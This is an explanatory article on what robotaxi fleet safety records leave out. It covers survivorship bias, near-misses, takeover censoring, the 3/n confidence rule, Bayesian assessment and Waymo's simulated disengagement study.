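# What the safety records of autonomous fleets leave out: survivorship bias, near-misses and prevented accidents

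## What does a fleet's safety record contain, and what drops out of it?

Several companies run robotaxis, which are taxis driven by a computer, in American cities. The largest, Waymo, provides more than 95% of US robotaxi rides, according to *A Crash Course for Robotaxis* (Bauranov, 2026). Each company operates a fleet, meaning many copies of one autonomous system that run the same or similar software. A fleet's safety record usually consists of the distance it has travelled and the number of accidents it has had. Bauranov reports that Waymo had logged 200 million miles with two deaths by February 2026. Such figures are useful, but they leave out many dangerous events.

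In a hypothetical trip, a robotaxi carries one passenger and a safety driver, who supervises the automation and takes over when needed. At the first junction the car misreads the traffic light and crosses on red, but no other traffic happens to be coming. A mile on, it drifts towards a cyclist and the safety driver grabs the wheel. Later it brakes hard for a plastic bag, and the van behind swerves into the next lane. Rain has flooded an underpass on the route. The driving software cannot distinguish deep water from wet road, but the operator has closed that street to the fleet for the day, so the car takes another route. At the kerb it scrapes a parked car. The damage is below the reporting threshold and the operator files no report, so the trip adds six miles and no crashes to the fleet's totals.

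A hazard is a condition or fault that could lead to harm, whether or not it has yet done so, such as the software's trouble with traffic lights and water. An accident is an event that does harm, which on the road means a crash. A near-miss is a harmless event that would have done harm if timing, position or someone's reaction had been slightly different. Bauranov reports that Waymo cars illegally passed stopped school buses more than 20 times in one school year. A fault that lets a car do this is a hazard even when the road is empty. If a child has to jump back, the event is a near-miss. If the car hits the child, it is an accident, the only one of the three that a crash count includes.

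### Crashes divided by miles

A count of accidents means little without the fleet's exposure, which is how much it has operated, usually measured in miles for road vehicles. Dividing accidents by exposure gives the accident rate. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), found 31 crashes of driverless Waymo cars in Phoenix between 2021 and 2024 that a reasonable person might have reported to the police. The cars drove 28.2 million miles there, which gives about 1.1 crashes per million miles.

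That rate needs a benchmark, the human accident rate, preferably from the same places and kinds of road. Teoh and colleagues estimated that Waymo's rate was 68% below the human rate across the areas they studied. Waymo publishes its own comparison by type of crash. Among crashes with a reported injury, it lists 10 between vehicles at intersections, compared with 262 expected from the human benchmark, and 57 front-to-rear crashes, compared with 102 expected.

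Both halves of the fraction depend on somebody's decisions. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, collects crash reports from operators under a rule called the Standing General Order. Teoh and colleagues began with 1,692 of these reports from all operators. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents that happened off public roads, were not really crashes, or occurred while a person was driving the autonomous vehicle, along with two that had no usable description. Of the remaining 736, they judged 159 (22%) serious enough that a person might have called the police. Someone who wanted an alarming figure could therefore quote 977 incidents instead of 159 from the same reports.

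Safety claims sometimes also leave out crashes that weren't the autonomous vehicle's fault. Koopman, in *Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes*, points out that people sometimes claim "no fatal crashes" when they should claim no *at-fault* fatal crashes. The distinction matters for Waymo. Noema's *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* counts two deaths and one serious injury in crashes involving driverless Waymos, and the driverless car was not at fault in any of them.

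No national rule requires operators to disclose their mileage. Waymo was the only company whose published mileage the IIHS researchers could use. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that IIHS wants NHTSA to require every operator to disclose mileage, and that Waymo supports stronger reporting requirements.

### Who is driving

How to interpret a mile in the record depends on who could have intervened. In a supervised car, a safety driver is ready to take over. A takeover counts as a disengagement, which is when the person or the system switches off automated driving. A driverless car has nobody at the wheel, but remote staff may still help it.

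That help takes two forms, remote assistance and remote driving. BSI (2023), the British standards body, defines remote assistance as information or advice that a remote operator gives when an event calls for it. The definition excludes driving and any immediate safety-critical intervention. An assistant might tell a stuck car which lane is open, but the car would still steer itself. Remote driving means the operator steers, brakes or accelerates. BSI also includes watching the road remotely in order to intervene immediately, so an employee with a video feed and an emergency brake would count as a remote driver. SAE International, whose J3016 standard is the source of most of the industry's vocabulary, does not treat remote driving as automated driving, according to Open Road Law Blog's *SAE Updates J3016 Standard for Automated Driving Systems with More Clarity* (2021).

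The federal crash data use one category for remote operators who advise the car and those who steer it. In the IIHS sample of crashes serious enough to report, every car with the operator type "none" belonged to Waymo, and every car with only a remote operator belonged to Cruise, the robotaxi company that General Motors owned. Waymo is known to use remote assistance too, so the codes probably reflect how each company filled in the form at least as much as what its staff did.

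In the invented trip, the safety driver kept the cyclist from being hurt. Without the driver, the same software on the same street might well have caused a crash, so supervised miles are poor evidence of how safe driverless miles would be.

### Wald and the returning bombers

Survivorship bias is the error of judging a whole group from only the members that passed a selection. The standard example comes from Abraham Wald, a mathematician in Columbia University's Statistical Research Group during the Second World War. In the popular version, officers saw that returning bombers had been hit mostly in the fuselage and wanted to put armour there. Wald told them to armour the engines, because planes hit there had not come back.

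What Wald wrote is drier and more useful. Wald (1980), in *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors*, works through an invented mission of 400 planes, of which 359 return: 240 without a hit, 68 with one, 29 with two, 12 with three and 10 with four. Suppose that only enemy fire downs planes and that a plane survives each hit with the same probability $q$. If a share $a_j$ of all the planes came back with $j$ hits, then a share $a_j/q^j$ must have taken $j$ hits' worth of fire in the first place. Added up, these shares have to equal the share of planes that were hit at all:

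$$\frac{a_1}{q}+\frac{a_2}{q^2}+\frac{a_3}{q^3}+\frac{a_4}{q^4}=1-a_0$$

Here $a_0$, the share of planes that returned untouched, is 0.6. Solving gives $q = 0.85$, so an average hit has a 15% chance of bringing the plane down.

To find a plane's weak spots, Wald compares where returning planes were hit with where hits would be expected across all planes. Let $\gamma_i$ be part $i$'s share of all hits, which he estimates from its share of the plane's area, and let $\delta_i$ be its share of the hits on returning planes. The chance of surviving a hit to part $i$ is then $q_i = (\delta_i/\gamma_i)\,q$, where $q$ is the overall chance of surviving a hit.

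| Part | Share of area | Share of hits on returning planes | Chance that one hit downs the plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engines | 26.9% | 19.3% | 39% |
| Fuselage | 34.6% | 38.6% | 5% |
| Fuel system | 15.4% | 15.4% | 15% |
| All other parts | 23.1% | 26.7% | 2% |

The planes that returned had 202 hits. If hits were distributed in proportion to area, about 54 would have been in the engines, but only 39 were. The count is short because planes hit in the engines were less likely to return.

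Wald's method requires two facts that the returning planes can't provide: how many planes set out, and how enemy fire spread over a plane. The second has to come from the dispersion of the guns or from firing trials with dummy bullets. Wald shows that the problem has no solution without it. If every hole is in one area, the guns may never have hit the other area, or every hit there may have been fatal. Similarly, if a fleet has had no crashes in flooded underpasses, its cars may cope with water or may never have encountered any.

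Casselman, in *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, looked for evidence of the popular story and found the memoranda and two vague mentions in a memoir by W. Allen Wallis, who had also worked in the group. He concluded that Wald gave the military no advice on what to do. That goes slightly too far, because Wald wrote in the last memorandum that its results can serve as "guides for locating protective armor". Casselman later added a postscript with a 1980 note in which Wallis recalled that the military did lean towards protecting the parts with the most hits. The reasoning is therefore certainly Wald's, and Wallis is a decent witness to the officers' inclination, but there is no known source for the scene in which Wald corrects them and they take his advice.

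### Six ways a danger leaves the record

Of the six gaps described below in a fleet's record, only one fits Wald's case of survivorship bias. A correction that works for one gap will often do nothing for another.

**Withdrawal of the fleet** is the omission that fits survivorship bias. Uber's test programme ended after one of its cars killed a pedestrian in 2018. Cruise closed after October 2023, when one of its cars dragged a woman whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. A survey of the fleets still running would include neither. In the IIHS data, 64 of the 105 driverless crashes that a person might have reported were Waymo's and 41 were Cruise's, and the 68% figure is based on Waymo's 64. Teoh and colleagues left Cruise out because they lacked usable mileage for it, and they warn that the result may not hold for other companies. The bias arises when a reader applies the finding about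 Waymo to robotaxis in general. Correcting it requires counting the crashes and miles of every fleet that ever operated.

Once a safety driver takes the wheel, nobody can observe what the software would have done next. Losing an outcome because observation stopped first is called censoring. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) examined 145 crashes in San Francisco and found that in 18% of them the automation had disengaged just before impact. In those cases, the takeover came too late. Successful takeovers leave no crash report, as noted in the study, so the crash files cannot show how many crashes safety drivers prevented. More supervised miles do not solve this, because safety drivers intervene during those too. The usual remedy is counterfactual simulation, a computer reconstruction of what would have happened without the intervention.

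The car that ran the red light avoided a crash by **chance**. It was observed all the way through the crossing, so the count of zero crashes is correct, but there is too little data to show the risk. If the fault persists, some later car will meet cross-traffic, though a small fleet may drive for years before that happens. Researchers can wait for more miles, or they can count near-misses using surrogate safety measures, which are numbers computed from vehicles' movements that show how close an event came to a crash. Time to collision, for instance, is the number of seconds until two vehicles would touch if neither changed speed or course. Crash reports are little use for counting near-misses. *SAVeD* (2025), a collection of videos of crashes and near-misses, was created partly because such reports systematically overlook events without damage or injury, and Bauranov makes the same complaint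 about the federal order.

**Avoidance by other road users** resembles a safety driver's intervention in that a human prevents the crash. The difference is that drivers like the one who swerved the van are part of ordinary traffic and will still be there after the safety drivers have gone. The fleet's crash rate is therefore still a fair estimate of how often it crashes in that traffic, but a bad estimate of how well the software drives, because other drivers help prevent some of the crashes. Here too, a long enough record will include the crash, when the driver behind is looking at a phone, and surrogate measures can reveal the pattern sooner.

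**Limits on where and when the fleet runs** keep the dangers outside those limits out of the record entirely. Engineers call these limits the operational design domain, which ANSI, the American standards institute, explains as the specific conditions for which a system is designed. This is the extreme case of too little data, because the fleet drives no miles outside the limits and extra miles inside them don't help. Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways in the years that Teoh and colleagues studied, so the researchers also excluded freeways from the human figures. That keeps the comparison fair, but it provides no evidence about freeway safety. Waymo later extended its service to highways. Noema reports that in June 2026 Waymo suspended highway driving and recalled the software on all its vehicles after several cars entered stretches closed for construction. Only tests or cautious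 driving in new conditions can show how the cars will handle them, however many miles the cars have driven on city streets.

**Non-reporting** occurs when somebody knows about an event but doesn't report it, or reports only part of it. The scrape at the kerb went unfiled because the rules didn't require a report. Cruise's omission was worse. Bauranov recounts that the company submitted a crash report in October 2023 but left out that its car had dragged the woman 20 feet. The remedy is to check operators' reports against other records, such as video, police files or insurance claims. Under-reporting also lowers the human crash rate used as the benchmark. Teoh and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of US crashes in 2019, and about a third of those with injuries, were never reported to the police. Comparing every bump that robotaxi operators report with only the human crashes in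 police files will therefore make robotaxis look worse than they are.

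## How much does a record without a serious accident prove?

A fleet whose complete record contains no serious accident may be very safe, or it may not have driven far enough to have had one yet. The United States has roughly one road death per 100 million miles driven, so a fleet could be three times as dangerous as human drivers and still have a fair chance of covering 30 million miles without killing anyone.

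### The 3/n rule

Assume that serious accidents happen independently of one another, at a constant average rate of $\lambda$ per mile. The number of accidents in $n$ miles then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events, and the chance of having none is $e^{-\lambda n}$. By convention, statisticians rule out any rate that would leave the record clean less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they cannot rule out therefore satisfies

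$$e^{-\lambda n}=0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \lambda=\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

After 100 million miles without a serious accident, the 95% upper limit on a fleet's serious accident rate is 3 per 100 million miles. A fleet with a higher true rate would have had less than a 5% chance of driving that far without one. This does not mean that the fleet has a 95% probability of being below the limit. The true rate may be far lower than the limit, but we can't tell that from the miles alone.

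Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation*, work through the case of deaths. The United States had 1.18 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2016, or one every 85 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a fleet averages at least 85 million miles between deaths, it has to drive three times that distance, 255 million miles, without one. A death on the way lengthens the test. With one death the fleet needs 403 million miles, and with two it needs 535 million. The general formula for $r$ deaths is

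$$n=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\chi^2_{0.95,\;2r+2}\times 85\text{ million miles}$$

where $\chi^2_{0.95,\;2r+2}$ is the 95th percentile of the chi-squared distribution with $2r+2$ degrees of freedom. Half of it comes to 3.00, 4.74 and 6.30 for zero, one and two deaths. For Waymo's two deaths in 200 million miles, the upper limit is about 3.1 deaths per 100 million miles, too high to settle the comparison with human drivers.

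The best-known version of this calculation is in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 paper by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. They used the 2013 death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, which gives 275 million miles instead of 255 million. They also asked how far a fleet would have to drive to prove more than this minimum, and how that distance changes for less serious events.

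| What the fleet has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its rate is no higher than the human rate, given a perfect record | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| It is better than human drivers, if it is in fact 20% better | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

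The bottom row shows how far a fleet that really is 20% better must drive to have an 80% chance of passing the test. The differences between columns matter more than those between rows, because a fleet can establish its rate of ordinary crashes within a few years while its death rate is still unknown.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety before launch through test driving alone. They imagined 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, which would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Real fleets have since grown much larger, so that scenario is dated, but the mileages in the table have not changed. Kalra and Paddock considered those mileages optimistic because they had treated the human rate as exactly known, when it is an estimate that changes from year to year.

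### What evidence from before the road can add

The 3/n rule uses only miles and accidents. Engineers usually know more about a car before it reaches the road, for example from simulations or from checks on a backup system that brings it to a safe stop. Bayesian statistics can include such knowledge. An assessor starts with a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible accident rates, and updates it as the fleet drives more miles.

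When little else is known about a system, a record without a serious accident supports only weak predictions. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider an observer who begins in complete ignorance and watches a program run for a time $t_0$ without failing. The observer's probability that it will run for a further time $t$ without failing is $t_0/(t_0+t)$. When $t=t_0$, this is one half, so by the same reasoning a fleet that has driven 50 million miles without a serious accident has only an even chance of driving another 50 million without one. Confidence about a much longer distance has to come from something other than the record.

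A strong prior would supply it, but priors are hard to justify. An assessor may be able to defend the statement "I am 90% sure that this car meets its safety target" but have no basis for dividing up the remaining 10%. When there are few accidents or none, the answer depends heavily on that division. Conservative Bayesian inference, developed by Strigini, Littlewood, Zhao and their colleagues, avoids the problem by assuming the worst possible division. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011), an early paper on this approach, starts from the observation that people can rarely be certain of a safety claim, so the doubt itself needs formal treatment.

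Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply the method to autonomous vehicles. The assessor states a target rate $\epsilon$ and a probability $\theta$ that the vehicle meets it. Infinitely many priors fit that statement, and the method finds the one that gives the lowest confidence in the claim being tested, which is that the rate is no higher than $p$. For a clean record, the worst prior puts all of $\theta$ exactly at the target and all of the doubt just above $p$. A far more dangerous car would probably have crashed already, so a car only slightly worse than $p$ is the hardest kind for clean miles to rule out. After $n$ clean miles, the confidence is at least

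$$C=\frac{\theta e^{-\epsilon n}}{\theta e^{-\epsilon n}+(1-\theta)e^{-pn}}$$

A company might aim for a car 100 times safer than human drivers and want to claim, with 95% confidence, that the car is at least as safe as they are. An assessor who is already 90% sure that the car meets the target needs 69 million miles without a death to accept that claim, while one who is only 10% sure needs 476 million. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles lies between the two.

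The saving of 200 million miles depends on being 90% sure, before any road testing, that a car is 100 times safer than a human driver. That is a lot of confidence to have in software that learned to drive from data. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the confidence could come from simpler backup systems, which engineers can check by conventional methods. After 43 deaths, however, their method needs about 79 billion miles to show a death rate 20% below the human one, while the classical method needs about 5 billion. This kind of prior belief also never supports a claim that the car is safer than its target, however far it drives.

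How much a record proves also depends on how detailed it is. A system that monitors the driving software can fail by braking for nothing or by not braking when it should. If the log records both only as "failure", the assessor can't tell how many were of the dangerous kind. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found that even cautious assessments based on such logs can be dangerously optimistic.

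A company can start carrying passengers before it reaches 95% confidence. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) proposes expanding a fleet in stages, using the safe miles driven so far to justify the next increase. This limits the risk at each stage because the fleet is still small when the company knows least about it.

### Twenty fleets, seven survivors

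These calculations concern one fleet, whose miles and accidents stay in the record whatever happens. Suppose instead that there are twenty fleets, ten with a true rate of 1 serious accident per 100 million miles and ten with a rate of 5, but nobody knows which are which. Each drives 50 million miles, and then every fleet that has had a serious accident closes.

One of the safer fleets would have 0.5 accidents on average over that distance, so its chance of having none is $e^{-0.5}$, or 61%. One of the more dangerous fleets would have 2.5, and its chance is $e^{-2.5}$, or 8%. On average about 6.1 of the safer fleets and 0.8 of the dangerous ones survive, 6.9 in all. Between them they have driven about 345 million miles without a serious accident. Someone could add up those miles, apply the 3/n rule and announce that robotaxis have at most 0.87 serious accidents per 100 million miles. The survivors'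 true average is

$$\frac{6.07\times 1+0.82\times 5}{6.89}\approx 1.5$$

Even the best of the twenty fleets has a rate above 0.87. If each surviving fleet drives another 50 million miles, the expected total is about five serious accidents.

The rule works only if a dangerous fleet would probably have had an accident. This holds for a single fleet chosen before it starts driving. After 50 million miles without an accident, the upper limit on its rate is 6 accidents per 100 million miles, and a fleet with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of getting that far without one. But the pooled record of the surviving fleets is always clean, because any fleet that has an accident is removed from the pool along with its miles. The record would be clean even if every fleet were very dangerous, though fewer fleets would remain.

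The same mistake can happen even if all the fleets are equally safe. If all twenty had a rate of 3 serious accidents per 100 million miles, an average of about 4.5 would survive by luck. Together they would have 223 million clean miles, which gives a calculated limit of 1.3, less than half the true rate. The guarantee also fails if a single fleet is chosen after the closures. If every fleet had a rate of 10, about one in 150 would finish 50 million miles without an accident, and the limit of 6 would be too low for each of those.

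Counting the closed fleets as well corrects the survivorship bias. All twenty fleets together drove a billion miles and would have had about 30 serious accidents, or 3 per 100 million miles, which is the correct average for the group.

Survival is still some evidence of safety. Half of the original twenty fleets were dangerous, compared with about 12% of the survivors, and the average rate was 1.5 among the survivors, down from 3 for the whole group. A passenger would be right to choose a survivor over a random fleet from the original group.

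### Why real fleets have closed

Closures distort the record only if they are related to safety. If ten of the twenty fleets had closed because their investors lost money on property, the other ten would be a fair sample.

Cruise is the clearest case of a closure that followed a crash. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes the sequence. In August 2023, days after the state allowed Cruise to run a 24-hour commercial service, its cars blocked emergency crews, froze at intersections and collided with a fire engine. At the time, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) could only suspend or revoke a permit, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet voluntarily. In a crash on October 2, a Cruise car stopped and then dragged a pedestrian. The DMV took away Cruise's permits after claims that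 the company had paused its video of the crash before the dragging. Cruise never regained permission to run without a driver, and General Motors later stopped paying for the robotaxi service.

Leaving Cruise out of an estimate for robotaxis as a group is therefore the same error as counting only the seven survivors. But the closure reflects more than bad driving. The DMV acted partly because of what Cruise had allegedly concealed, and a more candid company might have survived the same crash.

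California's wider numbers are harder to interpret. The California State Assembly paper counts 36 companies with a permit to test with a safety driver, down from a peak of 58. At least 22 companies have left since that peak, and possibly more, because new ones may have joined in the meantime. The DMV had taken action against only two companies, Cruise and Pony.ai. Pony.ai lost its permit after a test car hit a road divider and a sign in October 2021. The DMV later reinstated the permit, suspended it again over the company's test drivers, and reinstated it once more before Pony.ai moved its operations out of the state.

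The DMV's actions explain at most two of the departures behind the fall from 58 permits to 36, those of Cruise and Pony.ai, and may not fully explain even those. Cruise lost its permits for driverless testing and commercial service, but the 58 and the 36 count permits to test with a driver. Pony.ai had its permit back when it left. The paper gives no reasons for the other departures, so it is unknown how many companies left over safety and how many ran out of money.

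Even a full list of the reasons companies closed might not cleanly separate safety problems from financial ones. Cruise lost its funding after it lost its permits. Investors might also give up on a company because its software still makes too many mistakes to run without a safety driver. That company would close for lack of money, perhaps without ever having had a serious accident, but its closure would still leave one fewer weak system among the remaining fleets. Counting only the fleets that a regulator stopped would then understate how many weak systems had dropped out.

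### New software, old miles

The 3/n rule assumes that the same system drove all $n$ miles, but companies keep updating their software. A record of 200 million miles may combine many versions, and the current one may have driven only a small part of the total.

Koopman and colleagues object to keeping a fleet's earlier miles but no longer counting an accident once an update has fixed the fault that caused it. On this reasoning, no failure ever counts against a fleet as long as somebody can say that it has been fixed. As in the example of the twenty fleets, the company has in effect closed the version that crashed, but here it has kept the miles. To justify leaving out the accident, the company needs evidence that its engineers found the real cause and that the repair did not create a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much harm a bad repair can do,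 and that the obvious way to gain confidence in a repair is to run the software for a long time afterwards.

Koopman and colleagues therefore say that a company relying on road testing alone must reset its mileage count to zero after every repair. That is logical but very expensive, because it would mean starting another 255 million miles each time. An update that changes one rarely used manoeuvre surely doesn't make all the earlier miles worthless.

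With conservative Bayesian inference, an assessor can give a new version partial credit for its predecessor's record. Zhao and colleagues consider a Version A that has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough to show that it is as safe as human drivers given the strong prior above. Version B then replaces it. If the assessor is certain that B is no worse than A, B needs no further testing. With 99% confidence, B needs 19 million miles of its own. With 80%, it needs about 170 million. That is more than A needed, even though B gets some credit for A's record, because the assessor started out 90% sure that A met its target but is only 80% sure that B is no worse than A.

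Small doubts about an update therefore greatly reduce how much the earlier record proves. A change of season has a similar effect. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) keep the software fixed and ask how much a clean winter record supports a claim about summer. In their example, an assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. A thousand driving situations handled without failure in winter then count as much as about 120 handled without failure in summer.

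### One fault in every car

Human drivers have different habits, but robotaxis running the same software share the same faults, and some events will expose those faults across the whole fleet at once. Koopman and colleagues list clock changes, floods, coordinated cyberattacks and unusual-looking pedestrians at Halloween as examples. San Francisco had a milder case in December 2025, when a power cut put out the traffic lights and Waymo cars stopped in the road. The Assembly paper reports that the cars eventually finished their trips and have since received an update for blackouts.

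If accidents arrive in groups like this, the 3/n rule can be badly wrong. Consider a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 cars that drives 50 million miles a year and never has a serious accident in normal conditions. Once every five years, on average, the power fails across the city, and the software's response causes ten serious crashes in an evening. The long-run rate is ten crashes per 250 million miles, or 4 per 100 million. After two years the fleet has driven 100 million miles, and the chance that there has been no power cut is $e^{-2/5}$, or 67%. In that case the rule gives an upper limit of 3 per 100 million, which is below the true rate, although the rule should seldom give a limit that is too low.

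If crashes had happened independently at the same average rate per mile, the fleet would have had only a 2% chance of reaching 100 million miles without one. The fleet has driven a long way, but it has been exposed to the risk of power cuts for only two years in one city. Running twice as many cars over the same two years would have doubled the miles but provided almost no new information about power cuts.

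Assessors can allow for failures that occur in groups, but this requires extra testing. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference to test results that may depend on one another. It finds that consecutive failures require more further testing than the same number spread out.

### A long list of rare hazards

A fleet's accident rate may come from one common hazard or from many rare ones. A clean record looks the same in both cases. The 3/n rule is valid for both as long as conditions stay the same, because it bounds the total rate from all hazards, including those nobody has seen yet. The two cases differ when a company finds a hazard and fixes it.

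Suppose a fleet has a true rate of 2 serious accidents per 100 million miles. If a single fault causes all of them, repairing it after the first accident brings the rate to zero. If the same rate instead comes from 1,000 separate hazards, each causes an accident once in 50 billion miles on average. Over 50 million miles, each hazard has a 0.1% chance of causing an accident, and the fleet has a 37% chance of having no serious accident at all. If one hazard does cause an accident and the engineers repair it perfectly, the rate falls only from 2 to 1.998. The company could then truthfully say that it had fixed the cause of its only serious accident, even though its cars were almost exactly as dangerous as before.

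Real software seems to resemble the second case more than the first, at least in its later stages. Engineers find and remove the common faults early, which leaves the rare ones. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a command and control system that its developers repaired after each failure. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total running time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite a study of some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running time.

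Pony.ai's crash in 2021 came from a fault of this rare kind. According to the Assembly paper, a diagnostic function could mistake a tiny rounding difference for an error in the car's location. The function shut down the automated driving, and the car hit the sign within 2.5 seconds. Pony.ai corrected the code at once, and the federal regulator accepted the repair. That was good evidence that this fault was gone, but little evidence of how many similar faults remained.

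## What would have happened if the safety driver had not taken over?

The 3/n rule needs a count of accidents, but a supervised fleet's count leaves out the crashes that its safety drivers prevented.

Suppose that the software on its own would crash at a rate of $r$ per mile, and that safety drivers prevent a share $c$ of those crashes. The rate in the record is then

$$r_{\text{recorded}}=r(1-c)$$

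Suppose $r$ is one crash per 100,000 miles. A fleet whose safety drivers prevent 95% of crashes will record one per 2 million miles, and a fleet whose drivers prevent 99% will record one per 10 million. The second fleet's record looks five times better, although both use the same software. If the operators remove the safety drivers, both fleets will crash once every 100,000 miles, which is 20 times the first fleet's recorded rate and 100 times the second's.

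We cannot determine $r$ and $c$ separately from the record alone. A rate of one crash per 2 million miles could also come from much better software that would crash once per million miles on its own, with drivers who prevent half of those crashes.

The drivers' catch rate, $c$, can also change. Koopman argues in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* that people supervise automation less well as it improves. A driver whose car stops at only half of all stop signs will be ready to brake at every one, but hardly anyone will be ready at the thousandth after the car has stopped correctly at 999 in a row. Suppose an update makes the software ten times safer, so that it would crash once per million miles without a driver's intervention, while the catch rate falls from 99% to 90%. The record stays at one crash per 10 million miles. If the catch rate falls to 80%, the record worsens to one crash per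 5 million miles.

### Takeovers come at dangerous moments

Some censoring is harmless. If safety drivers took over only at the end of a shift, an analyst could get a fair estimate of $r$ by counting only the automated miles before each takeover. But drivers also take over because they expect trouble, so this method leaves out many of the moments in which the software would have crashed.

*Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) analyses crash records to show what tends to come before a takeover. Disengagements generally followed either a reckless move by another road user or a manoeuvre by the automated car that seemed to make its operator uncomfortable. For example, 44% of the automated cars' decelerations led to a disengagement. However, the sample includes only crashes, so it leaves out takeovers that prevented one, and 68% of the takeovers it does include were followed by an immediate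 collision.

Many takeovers are needless, so treating every one as a prevented crash overstates how many crashes were prevented. In a driving-simulator experiment, *Human-Machine Interaction in Automated Vehicles* (2024), people could switch between manual and automated driving whenever they liked. They took over in 34 of 48 automated runs, 19 times when the car drove cautiously and 15 times when it drove aggressively. Tesla owners interviewed for *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023) were often unsure whether they had needed to act, and they couldn't find out once they had intervened. One thought the car would have made its turn but found the manoeuvre scary. Another thought that letting go of the wheel would probably have led to an accident.

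Estimates of how often the software would have crashed can vary enormously depending on how takeovers are counted. Suppose a fleet drives 10 million miles, and its software alone would have crashed 100 times. The safety drivers prevent 95 of these crashes and take over another 9,905 times when no crash would have happened. An analyst would count 5 crashes if they ignored the takeovers, and 10,005 if they treated every takeover as a prevented crash. To get close to 100, they have to work out which of the 10,000 takeovers prevented a crash.

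### How Waymo replayed its takeovers

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) used counterfactual simulation to try to estimate what would have happened if the safety driver had not taken over. The researchers, who worked at Waymo, studied 6.1 million miles that its cars drove with safety drivers around Phoenix in 2019, plus 65,000 driverless miles up to September 2020. The roads had speed limits of up to 45 mph, and the cars did not run driverless in heavy rain or dust storms.

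For each takeover, Waymo gave the simulator the car's position, speed and acceleration just before the driver intervened. It then fed the recorded sensor data to the driving software and let the software continue driving. It used the version that had been in the car at the time. A newer version would have made the results look too good, since Waymo had learned from the same takeovers while developing it.

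Schwall and colleagues then checked whether the simulated car overlapped with the recorded position of another road user. An overlap is only a possible collision, because the other road user was reacting to the safety driver, not the software. In their example, a Waymo slows for a pedestrian near a crosswalk. The safety driver sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and returns to the original speed. In the simulation the software keeps slowing, and the car behind, which never needed to brake in reality, appears to drive into it.

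Where Waymo found an overlap, it replaced the other road user's recorded path with a model of how a person would have responded. After a delay, the simulated person brakes or swerves, within the limits of what people and vehicles can do. Waymo had separate models for heavy trucks, cyclists and pedestrians, and calibrated them on real collisions and near-collisions. In the crosswalk example, the driver behind would now have a chance to slow down too.

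If the vehicles still touched, the researchers graded the severity by what the car had hit, the speed and the angle. They used a four-step scale from S0, where no injury is expected, to S3, where critical injuries are possible. S1 begins at a 10% chance of at least a minor injury.

Fewer than 0.1% of disengagements, 27 in all, led to contact in simulation. The cars also had 20 real contacts. In two of those, the safety driver had taken over and made the impact milder, so Schwall and colleagues counted them as simulated contacts, at their simulated severity. That gives 18 actual and 29 simulated contacts, none graded above S1. In the eight most severe, three actual and five simulated, an airbag went off or would have been expected to.

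| Type of contact | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| Angled, as when a car turns or crosses in front of another | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipe in the same direction | 1 | 9 |
| Pedestrian or cyclist touches the stopped car | 1 | 2 |
| Reversing | 1 | 1 |
| Head-on | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **18** | **29** |

Taken at face value, these results mean that safety drivers prevented 27 of 47 contacts, or 57%. That is far below the 95% in the example above, but it combines very different kinds of crash. Takeovers prevented or softened nearly all the angled contacts but hardly any of the rear-end ones, because a safety driver can brake for a car that pulls out of a driveway but, when waiting at a red light, can do little about a car coming up too fast behind.

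Among all 47 events, angled contacts are almost as common as rear-end ones, but rear-end contacts make up 14 of the 18 actual events. Someone who saw only the actual events might conclude that the main problem was other people driving into the back of Waymos. Angled contacts also matter more, because on comparable urban roads angled crashes account for 24% of fatal collisions among human drivers and rear-end crashes for 5%.

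In four of the simulated contacts, a Waymo slowed and signalled for a right turn, and another car tried to pass it on the right. The safety driver took over each time, but in the replay the software made the turn and the two vehicles touched. The fleet had no actual contacts of this kind, so the problem did not appear in its crash count.

### How far to trust the simulated contacts

Waymo's reaction models are proprietary, so outsiders cannot rerun the 27 simulations or check the thousands of takeovers that the company judged harmless. No outside team appears to have published a replication.

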